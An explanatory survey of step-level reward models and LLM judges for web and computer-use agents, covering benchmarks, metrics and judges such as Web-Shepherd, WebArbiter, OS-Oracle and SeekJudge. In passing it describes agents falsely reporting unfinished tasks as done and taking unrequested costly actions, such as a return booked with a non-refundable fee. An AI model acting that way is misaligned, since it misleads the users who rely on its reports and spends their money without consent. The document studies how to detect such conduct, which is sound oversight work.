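# Step-level reward models and judges for web and computer-use agents

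## Judging a single action of a browsing or computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A browsing agent, or web agent, does the same inside a web browser. The user types an instruction, such as "book a table for four on Friday evening", and a language model chooses each click, keystroke and page load in turn. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use feature for Claude are early commercial examples. Tasks range from simple forms that take a handful of actions to long tasks that can take hundreds.

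Developers and users of an agent need to know whether it did its work properly. Human experts can tell, but they are slow and expensive. A rule-based check, which is a hand-written program that inspects the final answer or page, is fast, but someone has to write one for every task and it can reject good work. Many developers therefore use a judge, a model (usually a language model) that reads the record of what the agent did and grades it. They use judges to compare agents, pick the best of several proposed actions, select good attempts as training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a score. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow a written prompt. Others are specially trained, and one trained to score individual steps is called a process reward model, or step-level reward model.

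### What the agent does and what the judge receives

The agent is given an instruction, then repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action, which leads to a new observation. In *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 expert-labelled attempts by web agents, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) write this as o(i+1) = B(o(i), a(i)), where the browser B turns the current observation and the agent's action into the next observation. The agent also writes reasoning for each action, and the sequence of observations, reasoning and actions is the trajectory. A step is one action, the screen before it and, once the agent has carried it out, the screen after it.

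Each observation in that setup includes a screenshot of the page, the DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page), and the accessibility tree (a shorter text outline of buttons, links and fields). Together, the observations soon exceed what fits comfortably in one prompt, so the designer of a judge has to choose what to include. Some judges get only a list of actions, some get the actions and reasoning plus the final screen, and some get a second model's summary of what changed from page to page. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a desktop benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team, uses a single screenshot per observation and no text outline.

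A judge often needs the agent's reasoning to determine what a click was for, but that reasoning also contains the agent's own claims of success, which may be false. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web trajectories that gives screenshots priority over those claims when the two conflict.

Even a complete set of screenshots is only a partial view. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a process reward model for web navigation, treats browsing as partially observable because the screenshot and accessibility tree reflect only part of the true state. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a method for searching over possible actions, divides that state into temporary state, such as page elements, scroll position and open tabs, and persistent state, such as server data, cookies and browser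 storage. Much of the persistent state never appears on the page. A page can look unchanged after the server has recorded an order, or show "Saved" when the server has rejected the change.

A judge that only reads the trajectory has to infer hidden changes from what is visible. Researchers can avoid this problem on websites they build themselves. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten sites that each generate the visible page from an explicit model of the site's state, so a log records what each action changed. Nobody outside the company has such a log for a live shop or bank. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a different remedy, a judge that runs its own checks, such as opening a file or querying the environment's status.

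### Three questions about one action

An action can be good in at least three senses: it had its intended effect, it raises the chance of finishing the task, or it is acceptable to take at all. For example, a customer who bought a lamp and a kettle in one order might tell an agent, "Return the lamp from my last order."

| Step | Action and result | Intended effect? | Better chance of finishing? | Acceptable? |
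|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Clicks "Return items"; the button is inactive and nothing happens | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Opens a help panel, which explains that the customer must tick an item first | Yes | Yes, though the order looks the same as before | Yes |
| 4 | Ticks "Select all", which activates the button but marks the kettle too | Yes | No | Yes, since the shop has received nothing yet |
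| 5 | Unticks the kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Clicks "Return items" with a paid courier collection preselected; the shop accepts the return and charges a non-refundable fee | Yes | Yes | No |

Published definitions of a "correct" step mostly address the middle question, and they disagree about this example. *CUARewardBench* counts a step as correct if it raises the probability of eventual success, and as incorrect if it lowers that probability, so that the agent has to do extra work to repair the damage. Step 4 is incorrect on that definition. Step 2 is redundant because it leaves the probability unchanged. The annotators largely left out redundant steps because such actions do little harm and are hard to identify reliably.

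In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, human annotators mark a step as erroneous only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. Step 4 passes because step 5 reverses it. The paper's judge also sorts steps into nine finer classes, including "milestone" for completing a subgoal, "error correction" (step 5), "off path" for detours, and "false claim" for reporting an unfinished task as done. Each step gets exactly one class, and none is reserved for side effects, or changes the user did not ask for. Step 6 must therefore be labeled either a milestone or a wrong action, and a developer could not tell from either label what happened.

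### Before the action, after it, and at the end

A judge that scores an action before the agent takes it has only the current screen and the proposed action, so it must predict the result. A judge that scores the action afterwards also has the new screen. This helps at step 2, because an inactive button can look like any other in a screenshot, but the unchanged page shows that it is inactive. At step 6, judging afterwards is too late, because the shop has already charged the fee by the time it appears. Kim and colleagues give the difficulty of undoing such actions as their reason for scoring single actions. A model can write many solutions to a mathematics problem and let a judge keep one, but an agent that books a flight eight times cannot get refunds for the extra tickets.

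*WebOperator* uses simple rules to check for destructive actions both before and after they are executed. Before an action, it treats most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive and links as safe. Afterward, it inspects the network traffic, since GET requests normally just fetch data, whereas POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change something on the server. The later check has more information to use, but it can only limit the consequences because the action has already happened.

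Wan and colleagues label steps in hindsight, based on what later steps did with a result, so nobody could have assigned a step its final label when the agent took it. By their count, OS-Critic Bench labels 738 candidate actions that no agent executed, while their own benchmark labels 5,634 executed steps. A judge could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, which matters when comparing published scores.

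A trajectory judge grades the whole attempt, and its verdict can differ from the verdicts on individual steps. Papers also differ on whether the agent with the lamp succeeded. Lù and colleagues ask their annotators about success and side effects separately, so the run could count as a success with a side effect. *CUARewardBench* requires a successful run to be free of harmful side effects, so the same run would fail. Rosset and colleagues would probably fail it too, since they assume that users do not forgive unrequested purchases. But they also give a separate process score for how well the agent executed the task, and the run would lose only part of that score. Under their scheme, an agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password gets full process credit and a failed outcome.

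The final result also doesn't show how an agent fails. Chung and colleagues found that three small agents all finished between 34% and 37% of tasks. One of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, located the right item in 49.2% of tasks, against 43.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. But after finding the item, it completed the task less often, 73.9% of the time against 78.6%. A developer who saw only the success rates would not know that GUI-Owl needed practice at searching and UI-TARS at finishing.

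### Why a click is not a line of proof

Process reward models come from mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a worked solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. That step and all later ones were labelled incorrect, and the earlier ones correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied the idea on a larger scale, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and, in most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. The reward model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of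 many solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of a set of test problems.

The method is somewhat harder to apply to agents than to proofs. A grader can check a line of algebra using only the lines before it, but whether a click on "Confirm" went through depends on how the server responded.

Several actions may also be equally valid at one point. Kim and colleagues built training data by comparing an expert's action with alternatives from other models, but some of the alternatives were also valid. For example, clicking on a search box and typing straight into it lead to the same result. They used rules to filter out such cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Proofs can also take different routes, but an annotator can check each line of a proof without a reference action.

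Exploratory steps are even harder to judge. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it needs, but the step is necessary. The paper proposes scoring each step by two quantities from reinforcement learning. The first, called promise, is Q(s, a), the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. The second, called progress, is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take in that situation. Suppose our agent has on average a 40% chance of returning the lamp after its failed click, and opening the help panel raises that to 55%. The step then has a promise of 0.55 and a progress of 0.15, even though the order hasn't changed.

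Because a step's value assumes that the agent continues "in its usual way", it depends on which agent takes the step. Clicking "Select all" lowers the expected reward only a little if the agent reliably checks its selections, but a lot if it does not. The value also includes only what the final reward measures. If the reward is based on the lamp's return and ignores the courier fee, step 6 gets a perfect score. Even an accurate measure of progress therefore can't show whether a step is acceptable unless somebody has included the unwanted effects in the reward.

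The last difference is that an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending a message, whereas someone writing out a solution can cross out any line. The back button does reverse many wrong clicks almost as easily, so an annotator who stopped at the first error would throw away useful labels on the steps after it.

### Measuring how good a judge is

To test a judge, researchers compare its answers with those of human experts. Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 steps and found errors in 100 of them, roughly the proportion in the step labels of Wan and colleagues. The judge's results, invented for illustration, look like this:

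| | Judge flags an error | Judge accepts the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found an error | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Experts found no error | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 900 steps, an accuracy of 90%. That sounds good until one notices that a judge which never flagged anything would also score 90%. Other measures do better when errors are rare:

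- Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are errors: 40 / 80 = 50%.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags: 40 / 100 = 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 44%. It stays low if either one is low.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement left after subtracting what chance would produce. Two raters who flagged 10% and 8% of steps at random would agree on 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 83.6% of them. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

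The silent judge gets a recall of zero and a kappa of zero.

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on which answer counts as positive. If the same judge is scored on picking out correct steps instead of errors, the same table gives a precision of 860 / 920, a recall of 860 / 900 and an F1 of about 95%. Lù and colleagues treat success as the positive answer and report mainly precision, because they have in mind rejection fine-tuning, which trains an agent only on the trajectories a judge has accepted. Any failed trajectory the judge wrongly accepts becomes a bad training example. For a judge that guards against harmful actions, low recall on errors is the more serious problem.

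Small error rates per step also add up over a long task. If a judge is right on 95% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it is right on all 20 steps of a trajectory with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over 50 steps, the figure is about 8%. To be right on all 20 steps in 90% of trajectories, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per step. Independence is a simplification, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of menu will probably misread it every time. This concentrates the errors in some trajectories and leaves more of the others without any.

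How much this matters depends on what happens after a mistake. The judge in the table wrongly flags 40 of 900 correct steps, about 4.4%. If the agent stops to ask its user at every flag, and the errors are again independent, about 60% of faultless 20-step runs will include at least one needless interruption, which is a nuisance. The same judge misses 60% of the real errors, which is more serious if one of them is a payment, because a single miss can then lose the user money.

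## Ranking proposed actions before they are carried out

An agent can avoid some bad actions by proposing several and letting a judge choose among them before it acts on the page. Researchers usually test the judge on recorded tasks. At each step, they take the action an expert chose, add several alternatives they believe are wrong, and check whether the judge gives the expert's action the highest score. The test doesn't need a live website, so it is easy to repeat on a new judge. With one expert action and four alternatives, random scoring would rank the expert's action first 20% of the time.

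Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench, a test of this kind, and Web-Shepherd, a judge that later researchers often use as a baseline.

### How Web-Shepherd scores an action

The training data start from 851 tasks on 50 websites. Annotators wrote the tasks and carried them out while a tool recorded each action and page. For every expert action, Kim and colleagues prompted several smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for alternatives and kept up to five as "rejected" actions.

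The rules for filtering out valid alternatives depended on the expert's action. If the expert clicked on a button, a click on an unrelated element counted as wrong. If the expert scrolled, any other type of action counted as wrong. If the expert sent a message to the user, GPT-4o checked whether the alternative message was also correct.

This gave them 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 expert actions. They describe the dataset as 40,000 preference pairs, apparently by adding those two numbers. But each pair consists of one expert action and one rejected action, so there are about 31,000 pairs.

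Each task also has a checklist of subgoals that the agent must reach. GPT-4o wrote the checklists from the instruction and the expert's run. The items are deliberately coarse so that the order of small steps doesn't matter. For example, setting a size filter and a colour filter would count as one item. The researchers then had GPT-4o write checklists for further instructions, which brought the total to about 3,600. Once trained, Web-Shepherd can write its own checklist for a new task.

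To score a proposed action, Web-Shepherd reads the checklist, the current page, the earlier steps, and the agent's reasoning and action. It writes a paragraph of feedback, then marks each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". Kim and colleagues also trained versions without the checklist or without the feedback, and these did substantially worse. A version trained with the Bradley-Terry method, a standard technique that teaches a model to directly give the preferred action a higher score, also did substantially worse.

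The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each mark. For a checklist of L items, it is

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)],

where the sum runs over the items. Web-Shepherd writes five versions of its feedback and averages the five scores.

For example, a customer wants to return a lamp but keep the kettle from the same order. The agent has opened the order and proposes two actions: ticking the lamp, or ticking "Select all". The probabilities below are invented.

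| Checklist item | Tick the lamp: Yes / In Progress | Item score | Tick "Select all": Yes / In Progress | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Select the lamp | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Choose a return method | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Submit the return | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Average | | **0.50** | | **0.43** |

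The judge picks the lamp by only 0.07 because the two actions differ on one item out of four. If it had simply written "Yes" beside "Select the lamp" for both actions, they would have tied, which is probably why using the probabilities helps so much. With one version of the feedback, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd ranked the expert's action first at 67.4% of steps when Kim and colleagues scored only the words it wrote, and at 79.2% when they used the probabilities. With five versions and probabilities, it reached 86.1%.

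Under this formula, the score mostly measures how far along the task is, because an item stays at "Yes" once the agent has completed it. Opening the order is a perfect first action, but it completes only one item of four and scores about 0.25. If the agent then clicks an inactive button, that useless action also scores about 0.25, since the order is still open. The score can therefore be used to compare candidates at the same step, but no fixed cutoff could separate good actions from useless ones across a whole task.

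### Results on WebRewardBench

WebRewardBench has 776 steps, each with one expert action and four rejected ones. Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, provides 707 of the steps, and WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum, provides the other 69. GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL generated the rejected actions. For this benchmark, the researchers checked those actions by hand as well as by rule, so the test labels should be cleaner than the training labels.

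They report three measures. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the expert's action gets the highest score. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which this happens at every step. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of a score that is 1 if the expert's action ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A judge that ranks at random would average about 0.46, so a value of 0.5 is barely better than chance.

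The Mind2Web part has three subsets, covering new tasks, unfamiliar websites and unfamiliar subject areas. These are the results from 2025 for GPT-4o and the 8B Web-Shepherd, both with text input and a reference checklist that the researchers supplied:

| Test set | Tasks | GPT-4o: steps | GPT-4o: whole tasks | Web-Shepherd: steps | Web-Shepherd: whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 40 | 46.5% | 7.5% | 82.4% | 57.5% |
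| Mind2Web, new websites | 39 | 52.0% | 5.1% | 80.4% | 51.3% |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | 121 | 51.3% | 11.6% | 85.9% | 61.2% |
| WebArena | 20 | 53.6% | 15.0% | 95.7% | 85.0% |

Kim and colleagues give only the total of 220 tasks, but the size of each part can be inferred from the scores. Trajectory accuracy on WebArena always moves in steps of 5 points, which implies 20 tasks. The same reasoning gives 40, 39 and 121 tasks for the other parts, and the four sizes add up to 220.

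Web-Shepherd got every step right in 17 of the 20 tasks (85.0%), and GPT-4o did so in 3 (15.0%). With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 64% to 95% for Web-Shepherd and from 5% to 36% for GPT-4o. Web-Shepherd is clearly better on this test, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain. The tasks are short, averaging about three and a half steps. Web-Shepherd made three mistakes in 69 steps, each in a different task. At the same accuracy per step, and with independent errors, it would get every step right in about 41% of 20-step tasks.

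Web-Shepherd seems to lose little accuracy on unfamiliar websites. Its step accuracy is 2 points lower on new websites than on new tasks, and it is higher on new subject areas than on either.

The checklists matter more, and in normal use the model has no reference checklist. When Web-Shepherd wrote its own, its trajectory accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.0% on WebArena, and fell more on the three Mind2Web subsets, to 50.0%, 38.5% and 43.8%. GPT-4o reached a trajectory accuracy of 5.0% on WebArena with its own checklists. Its step accuracy there was 37.7% with no checklist, 34.8% with its own and 53.6% with the reference one. A good checklist helps, but GPT-4o couldn't reliably write one. The no-checklist result isn't fully comparable, because GPT-4o then gave each action a single rating from 1 to 5, so the scoring method changed too.

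With a reference checklist, adding screenshots to the text lowered GPT-4o's step accuracy on all four parts, most of all on WebArena, where it fell from 53.6% to 37.7%. The 3B Web-Shepherd also lost accuracy on the Mind2Web subsets but gained 1.5 points on WebArena. Its image version starts from a different base model, which could account for some of the difference.

A small trained judge is also much cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that the 3B model costs $4.67 per 1,000 instances, compared with about $436 for GPT-4o at the prices of the time. They also report that the 8B model raised a GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate on live tasks from about 24% to 35%.

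### When the "wrong" action is right

Despite the rules, some rejected actions are as good as the expert's. For example, if the expert scrolls down the order page to find the return button, the rule for scrolling rejects a click on a "Returns" link at the top, even if the link works just as well. A judge trained on such examples will learn to copy the expert's habits, and testing on them will penalize a judge for recognizing the link as a good alternative.

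The expert's reasoning may cause a further problem. The annotators recorded their actions but not their thoughts, so Kim and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-72B the screen that followed each expert action in the training data and had it write a reason for the action. The models that proposed the alternatives did not see the resulting screens. A judge could learn to recognize reasons written with knowledge of the outcome, without learning much about web pages. A language model also added the expert's reasoning to the benchmark afterwards. This problem is only a suspicion, but it makes a test with different data especially valuable.

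Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *WebArbiter*. Their benchmark, WebPRMBench, also pairs one preferred action with four rejected ones, but covers 1,150 steps in four environments. The Mind2Web part has 707 steps, the same number as in WebRewardBench, so they probably reused those steps. For the other environments, they took the preferred actions from agents' successful runs and generated new alternatives, which experts then checked. Successful runs can include detours and wasted clicks, so some actions labelled as preferred may be poor choices.

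Zhang and colleagues also trained their own judge, WebArbiter, on the same data as Web-Shepherd. Given two candidate actions, WebArbiter writes principles for choosing between them, such as whether an action makes progress on the task, and then uses those principles instead of a checklist to pick the better one. The researchers first trained it to imitate about 10,000 example comparisons written by OpenAI's o3 model, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

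The table shows how often each judge preferred the correct action to all four alternatives:

| Judge | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
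| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |
| The same, reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| WebArbiter, 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Web-Shepherd's result on Mind2Web is close to the roughly 77% that Kim and colleagues found when it wrote its own checklists, so Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have put it at a disadvantage. But on WebArena, where it had scored 95.7%, it now scores 43.9%. On WorkArena, which tests office tasks in business software, it scores 25.5%, hardly better than the 20% expected from random scores. Prompted GPT-4o, which did much worse than Web-Shepherd on WebRewardBench, beats it in all three environments outside Mind2Web.

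Training on Mind2Web can make a judge worse elsewhere. Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Mind2Web but lowered it on WebArena from 42.8% to 35.8%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the written reasoning but removed the principles, the judge scored 94.3% on Mind2Web, higher than WebArbiter itself, but only 41.5% on WebArena. A judge's score on unfamiliar Mind2Web websites is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a different kind of site, or with actions and reasoning from another source.

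WebArbiter transfers much better, but its average makes it look slightly better than it is. It leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points overall but by about 3 points outside Mind2Web, and GPT-5 is ahead on WebArena. The average also gives AssistantBench, which has 30 steps, the same weight as Mind2Web, which has 707.

Prompted judges picked the expert's action more often when they compared actions in pairs than when they rated each one separately. On the 707 Mind2Web steps, GPT-4o without a checklist ranked it first 52.6% of the time with pairwise comparisons and about 31% with separate ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures are 50.9% and about 13%. Some of the alternatives may have changed between the two benchmarks, but a gap this large suggests that separate ratings from 1 to 5 were a poor way to use these models. Ties are a likely reason, since a rough scale often gives several actions the same score.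 The pairwise results are also far above chance, since choosing randomly in each pair would rank the expert's action above all four alternatives only 1 time in 16.

### Predicting what the action will do

Kim and colleagues found that one of Web-Shepherd's most common mistakes on live tasks was misjudging an action's effect. For example, it gave scrolling a low score when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. It also generated checklist items that didn't fit the site, such as using a filter the site didn't have.

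*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives the judge a prediction of what each action will lead to. The researchers merged recorded runs that passed through the same page, which gave them 7,730 pages with several actions and the known result of each. They then trained an 8B model to describe an action's result. A second model was given only this description and two real pages, and had to pick the page that the action had produced. The 8B model earned a reward whenever the second model picked correctly, which encourages it to mention what is distinctive about the result and leave out the parts of the page that stay the same.

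On new examples, the trained model's descriptions led to the right page 80.8% of the time. GPT-4o's did so 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. If GPT-4o can't describe an action's result well enough to tell it from another's, it would probably also have trouble ranking actions by their results.

The predictions improved ranking. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on Web-Shepherd's data, without written reasoning, averaged 55.8% on WebPRMBench. Adding the predicted results to its input raised the average to 72.7%, close to WebArbiter's 74.6%. The gain on WebArena, from 52.7% to 69.2%, doesn't show transfer to new sites, because the prediction model had trained on WebArena pages. WorkArena is a fairer test of transfer, and the gain there was smaller, from 52.9% to 62.3%. With predictions from an existing model, WebWorld-8B, the judge scored slightly higher on WorkArena, at 64.3%.

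None of the published comparisons on WebRewardBench, WebPRMBench or OS-Critic Bench discussed here includes a reward model trained specifically on mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that is good at checking proofs would also be good at judging actions such as clicks.

### Is the best candidate good enough?

Even a perfect ranking puts some action first, whether or not any of the actions is good. If the agent proposes five useless clicks, a judge that ranks them will still recommend one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reject pairwise ranking for this reason in *OS-Oracle*. Their judge classifies each proposed action separately as correct or incorrect, so it can turn all of them down.

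To train it, they needed many examples of wrong actions, which are hard to find in expert recordings. They made about 150,000 by altering correct ones in four ways:

- They added actions that would do nothing, such as typing before clicking on the text field or scrolling at the end of a page.
- They put the agent on an unexpected screen and counted every action except "back" as wrong.
- They ended tasks too early, or added more actions after the task was complete.
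- They moved a click to a different element on the screen.

Some of these labels must be wrong too, because closing a pop-up window on an unexpected screen may be as good as going back. Still, the artificial errors worked better than asking GPT-4o to find wrong actions. In a comparison with 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong examples, the artificial errors raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 58.3% to 60.0%, while GPT-4o's labels lowered it to 55.4%.

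The final judge, OS-Oracle-7B, was trained on the full dataset and then with reinforcement learning. Part of the reward was for consistency, because the model sometimes explained why an action was right and then rejected it. Adding this reward raised the agreement between explanation and verdict from 90.5% to 99.6% but did not make the verdicts more accurate.

Wu and colleagues built OS-Critic Bench for testing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed one action for each of 738 recorded screens, and human experts labelled an action correct if it would advance the task, even if it differed from the recorded one. This avoids the main labelling problem of WebRewardBench. But all the actions come from one fairly weak model, and a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

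About half of the actions are correct. A judge that accepted everything would therefore have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of about 67%, which makes the published F1 scores less impressive than they look. If we assume an exactly even split, we can use accuracy and F1 to work out how many correct actions each judge accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected:

| Judge (2025) | Accuracy | F1 | Correct actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected | Accuracy on web and desktop only |
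|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 67.4% | 78% | 46% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 67% | 69% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 67.0% | 67% | 67% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 70.2% | 76% | 59% | 66.7% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 72.8% | 86% | 50% | 64.0% |

GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B have almost the same accuracy, but they would have very different effects as checks on an agent. OS-Oracle-7B rarely blocks a correct action but lets half of the wrong ones through. GPT-5 stops more than two-thirds of the wrong actions but also blocks a third of the correct ones. OS-Oracle-7B has a higher F1 score because F1 does not directly count wrong actions that are rejected.

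The last column matters because most of the benchmark's actions are on phones. The percentages imply 438 mobile actions, 152 desktop actions and 148 web actions. OS-Oracle-7B is strongest on phones. On the other 300 actions it scores below GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though 300 is too few to be sure of differences of a few points. Newer models have since replaced all three, but none of the judges in this test was accurate enough to approve actions unsupervised where a single mistake could have serious consequences.

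## Grading executed steps against human labels

A judge that grades a step after the agent has taken it can use the result as evidence. To test such a judge, researchers have people mark steps in recorded runs as right or wrong, then check whether the judge agrees. The results depend heavily on which steps people label. Right and wrong steps can be about equally common when people label only the important ones, but when they label every step, most are right, and the judge has to find a few hundred errors among thousands of routine clicks.

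### Labelling only the important steps

*CUARewardBench*, published in October 2025, labels only selected steps. Its runs come from OSWorld, a widely used set of Ubuntu desktop tasks. They cover seven agents and ten categories of software task, and each has fewer than 25 steps. Annotators looked for "key good" steps, which greatly raise the chance of success but which an agent is unlikely to choose, and "key bad" steps, which look reasonable but greatly lower that chance. They labelled 182 good steps and 164 bad ones. Some bad steps come from successful runs and some good ones from failed runs, so a judge can't do well just by guessing each run's outcome and marking all its steps to match.

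The researchers tested seven judges, all open-weight models, because they had large-scale training in mind. Four are general models. GUI-Owl, in two sizes, is an agent model built on Qwen2.5-VL, and SE-WSM is a small judge trained on 860 runs of just 43 Chrome tasks. The table shows their results with a prompt that presents the whole run:

| Judge (2025) | Accuracy on whole runs | Accuracy on steps | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected |
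|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, 106B | 80.1% | 66.9% | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.5% | 60.7% | 85.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75.4% | 64.0% | 67.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.6% | 55.8% | 67.0% | 43.3% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 73.2% | 59.5% | 89.0% | 26.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 69.9% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 26.2% |
| SE-WSM-7B | 54.8% | 54.9% | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Approving everything | 51.1% | 52.6% | 100% | 0% |

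Six of the seven judges did worse on steps than on whole runs, and the best of them was only 14 points more accurate than approving every step. Three of the larger or more specialised models accepted about two-thirds or more of the bad steps. With 346 steps, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 5 points, so the ranking among the better judges is uncertain.

The researchers conclude that steps are harder to grade than whole runs. That may be true, but the way they selected examples also favors this result. They chose bad steps that look reasonable and good steps that are not obvious, but did not choose similarly deceptive runs. Ordinary steps would probably be easier to grade.

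Another prompt stops at the step being graded. It shows the earlier screens, the screen before the action with a red circle where the agent clicked, and the screen after it. GLM-4.5V's accuracy with this prompt was 67.9%, almost the same as when it saw the full run. However, it rejected only 44.5% of bad steps, compared with 67.7% with the full run, and accepted more of the good ones.

The paper's explanation is that later screens reveal mistakes in actions that seemed reasonable at the time. This fits the results for GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but the other four models that the researchers tested with both prompts rejected fewer bad steps when they saw the whole run. GUI-Owl-7B rejected 59.1% of bad steps without the whole run and 26.2% with it. The whole-run prompt may be part of the cause, because its answer format has a field for the first error and a list for redundant steps, but no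 place for further errors.

Combining judges improved accuracy but left most steps without a verdict. The researchers took three verdicts on each step, two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts and one from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and kept only the unanimous ones. Unanimous acceptances were right 81.7% of the time and unanimous rejections 85.1% of the time. These percentages work out to agreement on only 156 of the 346 steps. Of the 164 bad steps, the judges rejected 40, accepted 20 and reached no unanimous verdict on 104. That may be acceptable for someone collecting training examples, who can throw away the doubtful steps, but it is much less useful for someone checking whether a particular run contains a mistake.

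The researchers examined 53 wrong verdicts that GLM-4.5V gave on whole runs. They attributed 19 to faulty reasoning, 16 to misreading the screen, 9 to misunderstanding the agent's action, 8 to not knowing the software and 1 to information that no screenshot showed. In one case, the judge didn't detect that an agent had left out the last few characters when striking through a line of text. In another, the judge had to infer the agent's action by comparing two screenshots, so it missed a click on "OK" in a dialog box.

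### Dividing the reading among four roles

SeekJudge, the judge by Wan and colleagues, addresses both of these problems. It never puts more than two screenshots into one prompt, because the researchers found that extra screenshots from the same run made a judge's verdicts worse. It also tells the judge what the agent clicked on. The work is split into four roles:

- **Condense** reads the screens before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
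- **Ground** reads the screen before the action and the raw command, such as a click at position 128, 453, and names the button or field at that position.
- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline of the whole run. If the timeline isn't enough to decide, it picks one screenshot and asks a question about it.
- **Analyze** sees only that screenshot and that question, and returns the answer as text.

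Seek and Analyze can go back and forth for up to eight rounds. Suppose an agent has to return a lamp but not the kettle from the same order. Ground might report a click on "Select all", and Condense that the return button became active. Seek could then ask which items have a tick beside them, and Analyze would look at that screen and answer "the lamp and the kettle". Seek finally gives the whole run seven scores, for things such as progress and the strength of the evidence for success, and puts every step into one of nine classes:

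| Class | Meaning | Verdict | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a subgoal | Correct | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where reading the labels isn't enough | Correct | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | Correct | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Follows the right path and fits no other class | Correct | 0 |
| Off path | Takes a detour or follows a wrong strategy | Correct | −0.05 |
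| Missed correction | Carries on past a clear warning, such as an error message | Correct | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Does something wrong that a later step uses or that spoils the result | Error | −0.15 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose identical result was already visible, for no later benefit | Error | −0.05 |
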